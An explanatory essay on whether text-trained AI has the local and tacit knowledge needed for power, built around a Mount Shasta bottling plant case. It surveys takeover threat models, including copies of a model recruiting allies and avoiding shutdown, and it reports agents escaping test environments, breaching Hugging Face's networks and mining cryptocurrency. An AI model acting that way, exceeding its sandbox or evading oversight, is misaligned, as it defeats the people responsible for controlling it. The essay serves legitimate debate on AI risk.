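# Does training on human text give AI the local and practical knowledge that power requires?

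## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of human writing. Companies now run many of them as agents, meaning a program lets the model pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code runner or e-mail. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much power such systems could gain. Much of the disagreement is about whether human writing contains the knowledge needed to get things done in a particular place. The situated view is that ability depends on a particular environment and on knowledge held there, so intelligence alone yields limited power. The text-and-networks view is that training on human text plus access to digital systems is enough to gain strategic leverage. The handover view is that people and firms will give AI systems the missing knowledge and authority by putting them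 to work.

Suppose a company buys a closed bottling plant outside a provincial town and tells an AI agent to reopen it. *We Advocate Through Environmental Review v. County of Siskiyou* (2022), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes a similar case at Mount Shasta in northern California, though no AI agent was involved. The firm that became Coca-Cola Dannon bottled groundwater there from 2001 to 2010. Crystal Geyser Water Company bought the site in 2013 and tried to restart production.

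A language model would bring a lot of useful knowledge to this job from its training. Handbooks, statutes and court rulings cover how a filling line works, what Californian environmental law requires and which agencies issue permits. Public files even include cleaning schedules. The California Water Boards' *Board Order R6V-2017-0006* (2017), which covers another Crystal Geyser plant, records that staff sanitise the bottle filler lines daily and clean them weekly, and lists the chemicals they use.

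There was no direct record of how much water the old Mount Shasta plant pumped, so no model could have read it. The county estimated the figure from the plant's electricity use, the pump's specifications, the depth to water and a rough value for the pressure in the pipes. For the reopened plant, it relied on Richard Weklych, a Crystal Geyser employee with about thirty years in the industry, who judged from the equipment and the working hours that two production lines would use about 217,000 gallons a day. Both estimates are public text today because the law required the county to write an environmental report. Before that, the information behind the first estimate was in utility data and engineering sheets, and the second depended on Weklych's experience. Turning knowledge that people hold into records that others can copy and use is usually called codification.

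### Power and intelligence

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the property to worry about is power, not intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans can alter the planet's climate although they differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference in power to knowledge, tools and technology. They divide the feared loss of control over AI into two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems power and that power then escapes human control. They accept that capability will keep rising, but hope to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, which many writers on superintelligence consider futile. Knowledge matters to the first step because if changing the world takes knowledge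 that a capable system cannot get, capability will turn into power slowly or only in part.

Other people may object to what one wants, so the definition of power should be the ability to change one's surroundings as one wants, including against the resistance of others. Crystal Geyser had money, equipment and experienced staff, but it did not reopen the plant. Residents and members of the Winnemem Wintu Tribe feared that the plant would draw down the water and bring noise and air pollution, and they fought it for more than seven years. Neumann (2021), in *After Years Of Protests, Crystal Geyser Abandons Bottling Facility Plans*, reported that local opposition was at least one factor in the company's decision to give up. A year later, the appeal court ruled against the county's environmental review, partly because the county had nearly doubled its estimate of greenhouse gas emissions after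 the public comment period closed. According to OPB's *Water rights groups win lawsuit in Siskiyou County over environmental review* (2022), the ruling could set a precedent but came too late to affect the plant.

### Tacit, embodied and local knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained that a cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and knows those acts only through what they achieve. Attending to them one by one spoils the performance. A pupil who follows instructions still has to discover how to coordinate the acts, and to that extent learns something the teacher could not say. Polanyi found the same structure in skills that are not manual, such as medical diagnosis and recognizing a face.

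The word "tacit" covers kinds of knowledge that differ in whether people could put them into words. The sociologist Harry Collins separates three. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping it secret, or nobody has realised that the newcomer needs telling. Somatic knowledge, according to the Chicago Reference summary of his book, consists of things our bodies can do without our being able to describe how. Collective knowledge belongs to the life of a group. Collins's example is the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what the people around him accept. Collins thinks that people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. He also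 warns that any real job usually involves all three.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but either have not put into words or cannot, and the difference matters a good deal. Embodied knowledge is skill held in hands, senses and practised routines. Most of it is tacit, though motion studies and recordings can capture parts of it.

Local knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts about a particular site, customer or moment, known to those who are there. The economist Hayek, arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), described it as "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing of a machine that stands partly idle, or of a surplus stock that someone can draw on when supplies fail. He added that even a highly mechanised plant depends on its surroundings for unexpected needs such as roof tiles and stationery.

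Writers on AI often treat local and tacit knowledge as the same thing. Two examples in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that applies Hayek and Polanyi to AI, show why the two should be kept separate. A farmer knows that one of his fields drains poorly in its southeast corner. He can tell an agent this in a sentence, even if he might struggle to explain how he learned it. A bank manager senses, in a meeting with a borrower, that something is off. She may be unable to list the cues she relied on, so an agent that asked her could learn very little.

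### How a model gets knowledge from text

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from repeatedly predicting the next token across its training text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each one from those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the token that actually comes next and x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. For example, training on a sentence about filler lines can raise the probability of "daily" after "staff sanitise the lines", and the adjustment leaves a trace of that fact in the parameters. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes question answering in the same form, as p(answer | question).

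Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model of 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They then tested it on sentences whose wording it had not seen used for that person, so that a right answer would show knowledge of the fact rather than memory of a sentence. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. When the model began to learn individual facts, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who had not appeared in training. The models were small and the data artificial, although the paper cites earlier work indicating that such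 models store facts much as large ones do. If the parallel holds, a model will learn what bottling plants are generally like long before it learns anything about a particular one, and it may invent a plausible answer when it lacks the particular fact.

Fine-tuning, or further training, is a poor way to add the missing facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it that "B is A". It also cites evidence that models generalise substantially better from information in their context, the text they process when producing an answer, than from fine-tuning.

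### What an agent can add at work

An agent can fill that context in several ways. It can use retrieval, which means looking information up while working instead of recalling it from training. With tools, it can run a calculation or read a networked meter. The plant's owner can give it access to private documents, and it can ask people questions. What training supplies is therefore a separate question from what an agent can find out later. No published text gave the well's pumping rate, which limits what training could supply, but an agent with the electricity data, the pump's specifications and the other two measurements could have repeated the county's calculation.

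An agent may not find out everything it could. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in fields such as routing, scheduling and staffing. Some facts, such as that one vehicle had to be back at the depot by 10:00, were held by an "operator" whom the models had to ask. When the models had every fact from the start, 5 to 28 per cent of their first plans were unworkable, depending on the model. When they had to ask, 58 to 98 per cent were. They uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that didn't, so their questions only weakly targeted the facts that mattered.

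The operators in those figures were simulated, but the researchers had modelled them on sessions with 19 human participants. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The test was harsher than most workplaces in one respect, because operators did not answer open questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful foreman would answer. It was also forgiving, since an agent could revise a rejected plan twice. With human operators and one of the cheaper models, revision cut the share of unworkable plans from about 33 per cent to under 8 per cent. A second attempt is much less of a burden with a delivery route than with a permit application.

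In other tests too, agents ask too little or ask the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, users who wanted information often left requirements unstated. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0 per cent of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model did so in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out and 53 per cent something the user had already stated. Asking more questions does not solve the problem by itself. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 asked a human four or five questions per task, compared with one or two for GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4 Pro, but did not necessarily make better use of the answers. Astra and Opus 5.5 are recent models, so agents may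 be getting better at asking, though 23 per cent is still low.

### Five kinds of requirement

The knowledge the bottling plant needs falls into four kinds, according to how an agent could acquire it. The first is published knowledge, such as the chemistry of cleaning, the mechanics of filling lines and the text of the law. The second is written but private records, which include the electricity data and pump specifications and, in most firms, maintenance logs, supplier contracts and years of e-mail. The third is unwritten facts that one could learn by asking or looking, such as which valve sticks, which contractor will come out on a Sunday and whether the neighbours' wells have dropped. These include Collins's relational knowledge and much of Hayek's local knowledge. The fourth is skill held in bodies or teams, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that a bearing is failing or the way a crew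 hands over a running line between shifts.

The remaining requirements are money, legal authority, trust and the ability to do physical work, none of which is knowledge. Crystal Geyser needed building permits from the county, a wastewater permit from the city, the regional water board's approval for its discharges and the air quality district's approval for its generators and boilers. An agent could know every rule behind these permits and still have to wait for officials to grant them. The company sold the site in 2022, and one of the plant's opponents said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Crystal Geyser sells scrapped bottling facility in Siskiyou County* (2022) that the deed forbids the new owner to bottle or distribute water there. If he is right, expertise in bottling would not help an agent that was now ordered to reopen the plant.

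| Requirement | How an agent could get it | Disputes that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Training or retrieval | How well models know rare facts and little-documented places |
| Written but private records | Access from the owner, or a break-in | Whether firms will hand over their records; how far networks reach |
| Unwritten facts | Questions, cameras, sensors, a person sent to look | Hayek's knowledge of time and place; undocumented software and its workarounds |
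| Skill in bodies or teams | Recordings and practice, or directing people who have the skill | What text conveys of a craft; physical work directed from a distance |
| Money, legal authority, trust, hands | Earning, hiring, persuasion, delegation | Reach into finance, freight and government; trust; people who gained wealth or influence only online |

A requirement can move from one row to another. Weklych's estimate was at first his own judgment and later appeared in a public report, but the report contains his figures and main reasons, not all that he learned in thirty years of running plants. Whoever wants the plant open does not need to have all this knowledge personally. Crystal Geyser, for example, employed Weklych and did not need to know what he knew. But Hayek wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to that person or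 make them with his active cooperation.

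## The case that power depends on knowledge no text contains

Crystal Geyser could draw on Weklych's experience because it was a company with money and a place in the bottling trade. Supporters of the situated view doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI system such a position. Their arguments differ, and they disagree about whether an AI system could find the missing knowledge if it looked for it.

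### Intelligence inside a larger system

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, set out an early version of the view in a 2017 essay. The essay argued against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI slightly better than people at general problem-solving designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fears such an outcome, quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

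Chollet argues that a brain works only with a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, so he rejects the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without changing anything around it. He imagines putting a newborn human brain into an octopus and doubts that it would survive more than a few days, because a human brain is suited to hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He says that children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, can no longer learn language when they return. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. The theorem is the weakest part of his case because, as Yudkowsky answers, the actual world is orderly, and a method only needs to be good at finding the kinds of pattern the world contains.

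Chollet argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few problems that required their talent. He thinks that people's surroundings still hold them back more than their brains do. He argues that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person, because otherwise people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional control over their lives, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are too alike for this to reveal much about minds that are vastly larger or faster. In Chollet's view, human abilities grow because civilisation accumulates tools and knowledge, and "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

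In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part mostly turns another into the bottleneck. The argument fits the Mount Shasta case, where a more brilliant plant manager would have faced the same permits and lawsuit. Chollet accepts that technology improves itself, as when better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, but he expects this to produce steady progress. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had in the previous half-century.

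Chollet's argument nevertheless leaves a lot of room for language models, because he counts books, mathematics, science and the internet as "externalized intelligence", and models now train on a good deal of it. They do not get the other parts of the environment he describes by reading: bodies, institutions and other people.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains in more detail why individual intelligence might give someone so little power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced much of Bob's power, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He inherits other people's inventions, and banks and instant messaging let him coordinate with strangers worldwide, whereas Alice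 could hope at best for an occasional meeting of tribes.

For the same reason, Grace doubts that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would soon have better weapons than a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it. She argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. Her argument applies to a small number of AI systems. She allows that systems that are together more capable than a large number of people could make great progress, and this exception is important because a company can run many copies of one model.

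Some of what people inherit comes from copying habits or using objects. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the thought that went into his machinery, which he may be unable to explain. Grace expects AI systems to have these sources too if people give them the same options, and her best guess is that they would extract information and coordinate better than people do. She thinks a system's power is limited by what society lets it do. A person's power today depends on whether others employ her, pay her, listen to her or elect her, and people may refuse to do any of this for an AI. If an AI works but its wages go to its owner, working will not make it powerful either.

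### Ball's argument step by step

*2023*, an essay on AI risk from early 2026 by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, is subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". In it, Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from observed data. The more intelligent of two observers finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds them sooner or from fewer examples. He fully expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves by this definition, and strongly suspects that they will do so within a decade. He doubts only that the machines could then do whatever they liked.

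Ball first separates intelligence from knowledge. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but that he would beat Aristotle in a modern physics or biology test. He then imagines Aristotle raising a baby in ancient Greece who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000. Ball strongly doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles. He is answering Yudkowsky, who by Ball's account has claimed that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. Ball says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could go almost instantly from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery of it.

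The child shows how little raw intelligence achieves without knowledge, but is not much like a language model. Aristotle's pupil would lack more than two thousand years of results, and a model has read a large part of them. The model still lacks what nobody has discovered yet and what people know but have not published, and Ball gives an example of each.

Ball illustrates knowledge that nobody yet has by imagining a dry planet with mountains that will soon gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligent AI gets a map of the planet and has to predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will lie in fifty years. Ball thinks no computation could find the answer faster than the events themselves unfold. He takes the idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to go through all the steps. Ball holds that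 this limit can arise in some, but not all, dealings with any complex system, including cells, ecosystems and economies. People learn about such systems mainly by trying things out, in experiments or new businesses, which takes time and often money. He thinks AI could speed this up, and has promoted automated laboratories that would run thousands of experiments in parallel.

Exact prediction is a very high standard, however. Someone who wanted control of the planet's water could make do with a rough forecast, wait to see where the rivers ran, or dig a channel. Irreducibility also limits an AI's human rivals as much as it limits the AI. A commenter under *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general objection that an AI can fall well short of omniscience and still have ample room to surpass people.

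Ball uses the chipmaker TSMC as an example of knowledge that people have but have not published. Some of the company's information is secret, and he says Taiwanese law forbids making it public. Other knowledge in the firm cannot be written down, and no single employee has all of it. Because a network of people holds this knowledge collectively, Ball calls the company a "meta-organism" that others cannot easily replicate. He presents this as a restatement of Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. The secrets would be like the pump specifications at Mount Shasta, which an owner can share and a thief can copy. The collective know-how is much harder to get, because no document contains it and no one person could reveal all of it.

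The last step of the argument combines these limits with others. Ball thinks that to take over the world, an AI would need to acquire capital, deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, discover obscure and deliberately hidden knowledge, and get past many procedures with human oversight built in. His confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles, and he does not say that any one of them would be enough. The combination adds less if a single advantage, such as money, could remove several obstacles at once. He thinks a takeover by a hostile AI would fail even without safeguards designed for AI, but he expects misuse of AI to cause deaths and possibly catastrophes.

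Ball wrote before the summer of 2026, when an incident at OpenAI tested human oversight. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), agents exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and then entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The commentary describes the episode as an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but notes that the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere and that their parameters kept running on OpenAI's computers. The incident is evidence against relying on oversight where the obstacles are software, but it has little bearing on capital or on know-how like TSMC's.

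### Knowledge shut inside organisations

The journalist Timothy B. Lee drew on Hayek to make a similar argument in late 2023, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. Lee thinks chess has misled people about AI. A chess program has complete information about the board, the rules never change, and it can calculate where each move leads. As a student, he helped write one that listed every possible four-move sequence, scored the resulting positions and worked backwards to the best move. More computing power makes such a program stronger. For most important tasks, Lee argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. If a physics student reaches the frontier of her subject after twenty textbooks, another 180 will add little, and further progress has to come from her own discoveries. Discovery can take many experiments. Edison,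 for example, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament.

Lee then asks who would end up with the power. Computing power can be used for any task, but knowing French literature well does not help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expects rocket companies to make, or help make, the best AI for designing rockets, and chip companies to do the same for chips. He thinks armies and arms manufacturers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI trying to build robot soldiers. Lee finds it entirely possible that AI will surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but he rejects the idea that one system will surpass them at all these tasks, and fast enough to take over the world. He also suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks, but his argument about who holds the knowledge does not depend on that forecast.

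One reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading people with this knowledge to help it. A commenter who appears to be Lee replied at Understanding AI that the information is scattered in small pieces across an organisation or industry, and that workers could not put some of it into words even if they wanted to. The commenter added that an AI could gather it, but not much faster than a person could, and that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably tell them to stop answering.

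This argument is good for strangers but much weaker for an AI that the company itself has installed, because the staff would expect to answer its questions. Lee's own forecast is that firms with specialised knowledge will put it into AI systems. Power then stays widely spread only if those systems remain separate and under their owners' control, and dispersed knowledge guarantees neither.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that unwritten knowledge mainly slows AI development. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers have to learn it by trying AI out in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy concerns and regulation slow the sharing of what they learn. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar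 loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and that driving produced better data, but safety concerns limited each round and the process took over two decades.

Trial in real conditions can reveal flaws that internal tests miss. The company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had been relying on the judgement it was supposed to anticipate.

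Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, as distinct from capability, relies less on missing knowledge than on people's caution. They expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor matters before trusting a system with consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also argue that an AI should be compared with a person who has AI to help. But caution is a choice that competition can weaken, whereas TSMC could not quickly transfer its collective know-how even if it chose to. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in any account of who could gain power over whom.

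### Absence, acquisition and necessity

The idea that AI lacks the knowledge power requires combines three claims: that the knowledge is absent from text, that an AI system could not acquire it later, and that nobody can gain power without it. These writers differ on all three, though they are easy to cite together in support of the idea.

| Writer | Is the knowledge absent from text? | Could an AI system acquire it later? | Does power require it? |
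|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | He does not say so, and counts books and the internet as part of civilisation's intelligence | Only as mind, body and surroundings develop together | Power requires a suitable environment, of which knowledge is one part |
| Ball | Much of it is | Yes, but slowly and at a cost; for some outcomes one has to wait | A takeover does, along with capital and a way past oversight |
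| Lee | Much economically important knowledge is | Yes, but not much faster than a person could | Yes, for many problems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Much of what organisations know is | Yes, sector by sector | Useful applications do; power depends more on the authority people grant |
| Grace | Some of it may be | Probably, and better than people, given the same options | Yes, along with roles, rights and relationships |

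The best supported of the claims is that some useful knowledge is absent from text, and the pumping rate at Mount Shasta is a small example. None of these writers says outright that an AI could never acquire such knowledge. Ball comes closest, but he says only that others cannot easily replicate TSMC's knowledge. Most of the situated view therefore supports only the conclusion that lacking this knowledge would delay AI systems in gaining power. A delay can be valuable because it gives people time to notice what a system is doing and stop it, but its length depends on how quickly AI systems can learn by asking, watching and experimenting.

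Whether power requires this knowledge depends on what an AI is trying to do. An AI that meant to do without people altogether would have to replace TSMC, so Ball's example is strong in that case. A critic commenting under Ball's essay concedes that a takeover seems unlikely while AI systems cannot do all the work of the economy, largely because they could not sustain themselves afterwards. An AI that wanted influence over a world still full of people would need far less knowledge, since it could order chips as TSMC's customers do, without knowing how to make them.

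## The case that text and networks are enough

If an AI can order chips without knowing how to make them, it may need little beyond what it has read and a connection to the systems through which people talk, pay and work. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view. He gave much of the reasoning in his 2017 reply to Chollet for MIRI, before language models could do much. Chollet had accused believers in an intelligence explosion of picturing intelligence apart from its surroundings. Yudkowsky answers that he knows of no major technical writer in the field, himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom included, who does so. He claims that some minds cope with a far wider range of environments than others. People, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. Evolution never prepared them for it, but the Moon is orderly enough for past experience to remain a guide.

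### Learning a new place

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that may not be fair. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73, whatever happens. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the assumption that every possible bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first toss, the estimated probability that the next toss lands heads is one half. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds.

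If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed guess is right from the start. Yudkowsky estimates that Laplace's rule will probably reach roughly three quarters in the first dozen tosses and close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed guess stays wrong for ever, while Laplace's rule approaches the correct figure. People are more general still, because they notice when heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot represent. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the most general end of the scale. This theoretical method, which no real computer could run, considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours those that come from short programs.

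In these terms, local knowledge is like starting with the 0.73. Weklych began with roughly the right number for a bottling line, which a newcomer would have to find. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of a new place, but says this does not tell us whether it needs three days or three decades. In response to Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus, Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He says they could also train software to do it with Chollet's library, Keras.

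Yudkowsky mentions an exception, that starting knowledge matters a great deal if the first few tosses are very important to survival. A lot of local knowledge is valuable for this reason. Nobody could apply for the Mount Shasta permits two hundred times and average the results, and one clumsy meeting with the residents might have made all the later ones harder. Coin tosses also take little effort and show their result at once, whereas a mistake about groundwater may take years to appear. The example therefore fits valves and filler lines well, because a plant can test them many times in a week, but it fits permits and neighbours poorly.

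In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that minds much smarter than ours would need less evidence than we do. At best, each bit of information that a learner could not already predict rules out half the probability it assigns across its hypotheses. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one explanation among about a million, and a short e-mail contains far more than twenty bits. But only a perfect learner that has already thought of the true explanation could reach this limit, and only if the bits are relevant. In planning tests by Tang and colleagues, models often failed to ask for the facts that would have changed their plans, so current systems seem to be far from this limit.

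### Loading culture into a machine

Chollet argued that most human ability lies in civilisation, outside the individual brain. Yudkowsky agrees that this is how people learn the board game Go. They study old games and play against masters, and the most talented person alive would lose to a first-dan professional if she had to work out the game alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of recorded human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none of them and far surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks why a machine could not overtake people in the same way at reasoning well or doing science. He says human civilisation also taught itself, since it did not learn from aliens.

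The part of this argument about loading culture has held up well, since language models now learn from far more of human culture than the records of one game. The part about self-play is weaker. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play an enormous number of games entirely on a computer. People built up civilisation's knowledge by dealing with the actual world over thousands of years. An AI could practise running a bottling plant in simulation only if someone had first put the plant's real behaviour into the simulator, and according to the situated view, that behaviour is exactly what the AI does not know.

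Yudkowsky has a better answer on feral children, whom Chollet cited to show that intelligence comes from culture. A species can evolve to rely on anything its environment always supplies. Human sight does not develop properly without light in childhood, but this does not mean that light contains all the information needed to see. Children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. The failure of feral children to learn language therefore reveals little about how much information culture provides, or whether engineers could provide it another way.

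Chollet also held that it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, so no single AI could go on to build a better one. Yudkowsky replies that single systems have already outperformed civilisation at particular problems, as IBM's Deep Blue did at chess. He adds that the champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people pool their thinking very inefficiently, presumably because speech is slow. This is probably true, but everyone in the forum could see the whole board. In a company or a town, people know different things, and a group's advantage over an individual comes largely from that, as Hayek argued.

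Yudkowsky says that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and he cites the exponential growth of the world economy. However, he guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not run new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still fit a year's progress into about a week.

### Words and other people's hands

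Even a mind that learns quickly needs some way to act on the world. *Superintelligence FAQ* (Scott Alexander, 2016) considers the objection that one superintelligence would be as helpless among humans as one unarmed human among lions. Alexander answers that the human among lions has no materials to work with, whereas the AI would have all of human civilisation. He writes that Hitler took over a continent through oratory and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices, while other people did the fighting. Alexander treats Hitler as a lower bound on what a superhuman persuader could do, and the unknown inventor of Bitcoin as a lower bound on what a superhuman programmer with internet access could do.

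Hitler is a lower bound only if his skill with words explains his success, and it explains only part of it. He also had a party, a country in crisis and the legal right to hold office, and many gifted speakers have never gained power. His career does show that a leader whom people already accept can move an army with words alone. It is harder to say how an AI would gain that acceptance, and Grace's doubts about whether people would employ, follow or elect an AI apply here.

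Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, does without superhuman talent altogether. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and argues that the danger would come from the number of copies. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then:

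10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and he thinks we would be right to worry about them. Like those people, the AIs could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. He also expects they would find somewhere to run where people could not switch them off.

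Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. His estimate of several hundred million new remote workers is based only on computing power. Those workers would also need tasks, customers and access to accounts, and many jobs cannot absorb remote staff that quickly.

Running many copies of a model helps with local knowledge, though less than the number of copies suggests. All the copies come from the same training, so if the training data didn't include the pumping rate at Mount Shasta, every copy lacks it. But a company with a hundred million copies could assign one to every factory, to read its records and question its staff all year. Lee's doubt that an AI could gather scattered knowledge much faster than a person applies to each copy, but not to all of them together. The harder problem would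 be getting the staff at all those factories to answer.

### Answers to Ball

Ball's essay drew several replies in 2026. The most detailed, *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* by the Substack writer Alon, answers Ball's four obstacles one at a time. On complex systems, Alon makes the common objection that an AI only needs to handle them better than people do.

Alon replaces Ball's child prodigy in ancient Greece with an alien mind in a data centre that, unlike the child, holds much of what humanity has written. The rest of the world is frozen. The alien makes ten thousand copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, so one day gives it 100,000 days of thought, or about 274 years. But freezing the world also removes the problem Ball raised. The alien could get a long way in mathematics or software in 274 years, but it would not make one new observation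 of a chip factory, a cell or a town council.

Alon expects a lot from connecting facts published in separate fields. Larry Page, for example, developed Google's PageRank after recognising that web links work like academic citations. Alon also cites the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, which arose when a physicist applied nuclear trace analysis to a layer of clay that had puzzled palaeontologists. A well-read machine might have had either idea, but somebody would still have had to analyse the clay.

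Alon replies to the TSMC example that people already extract hidden knowledge. They break into computers, trick or bribe insiders, set up sham companies in a supply chain, and piece together patents, job advertisements and satellite pictures. The county used this last method lawfully when it estimated the pumping at Mount Shasta. Alon points out that at least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He also reports that in 2025 nine TSMC engineers took more than 1,000 photos of confidential diagrams for its 2-nanometre chips.

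These cases are good evidence about secrets but weaker evidence about skill. A photograph of a process diagram captures what TSMC wrote down, and Ball argued that no document contains the rest. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and it needed its own scientists and factories to do so. More promising ways to get collective know-how are to hire the people who have it or to buy what they make, and both take money.

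Alon thinks money would be easy for an AI to get. He reports that ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, escaped its test environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. If his account is accurate, it shows an agent seizing computing power for itself, but not that an agent could hold a fortune and spend it unnoticed. He also argues that relying on human oversight is like expecting a prison to hold someone cleverer than all its guards and designers combined. The comparison assumes that being cleverer is enough to escape, but even a brilliant prisoner needs a guard to make a mistake or a door to be left open.

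### Abilities that no system has shown

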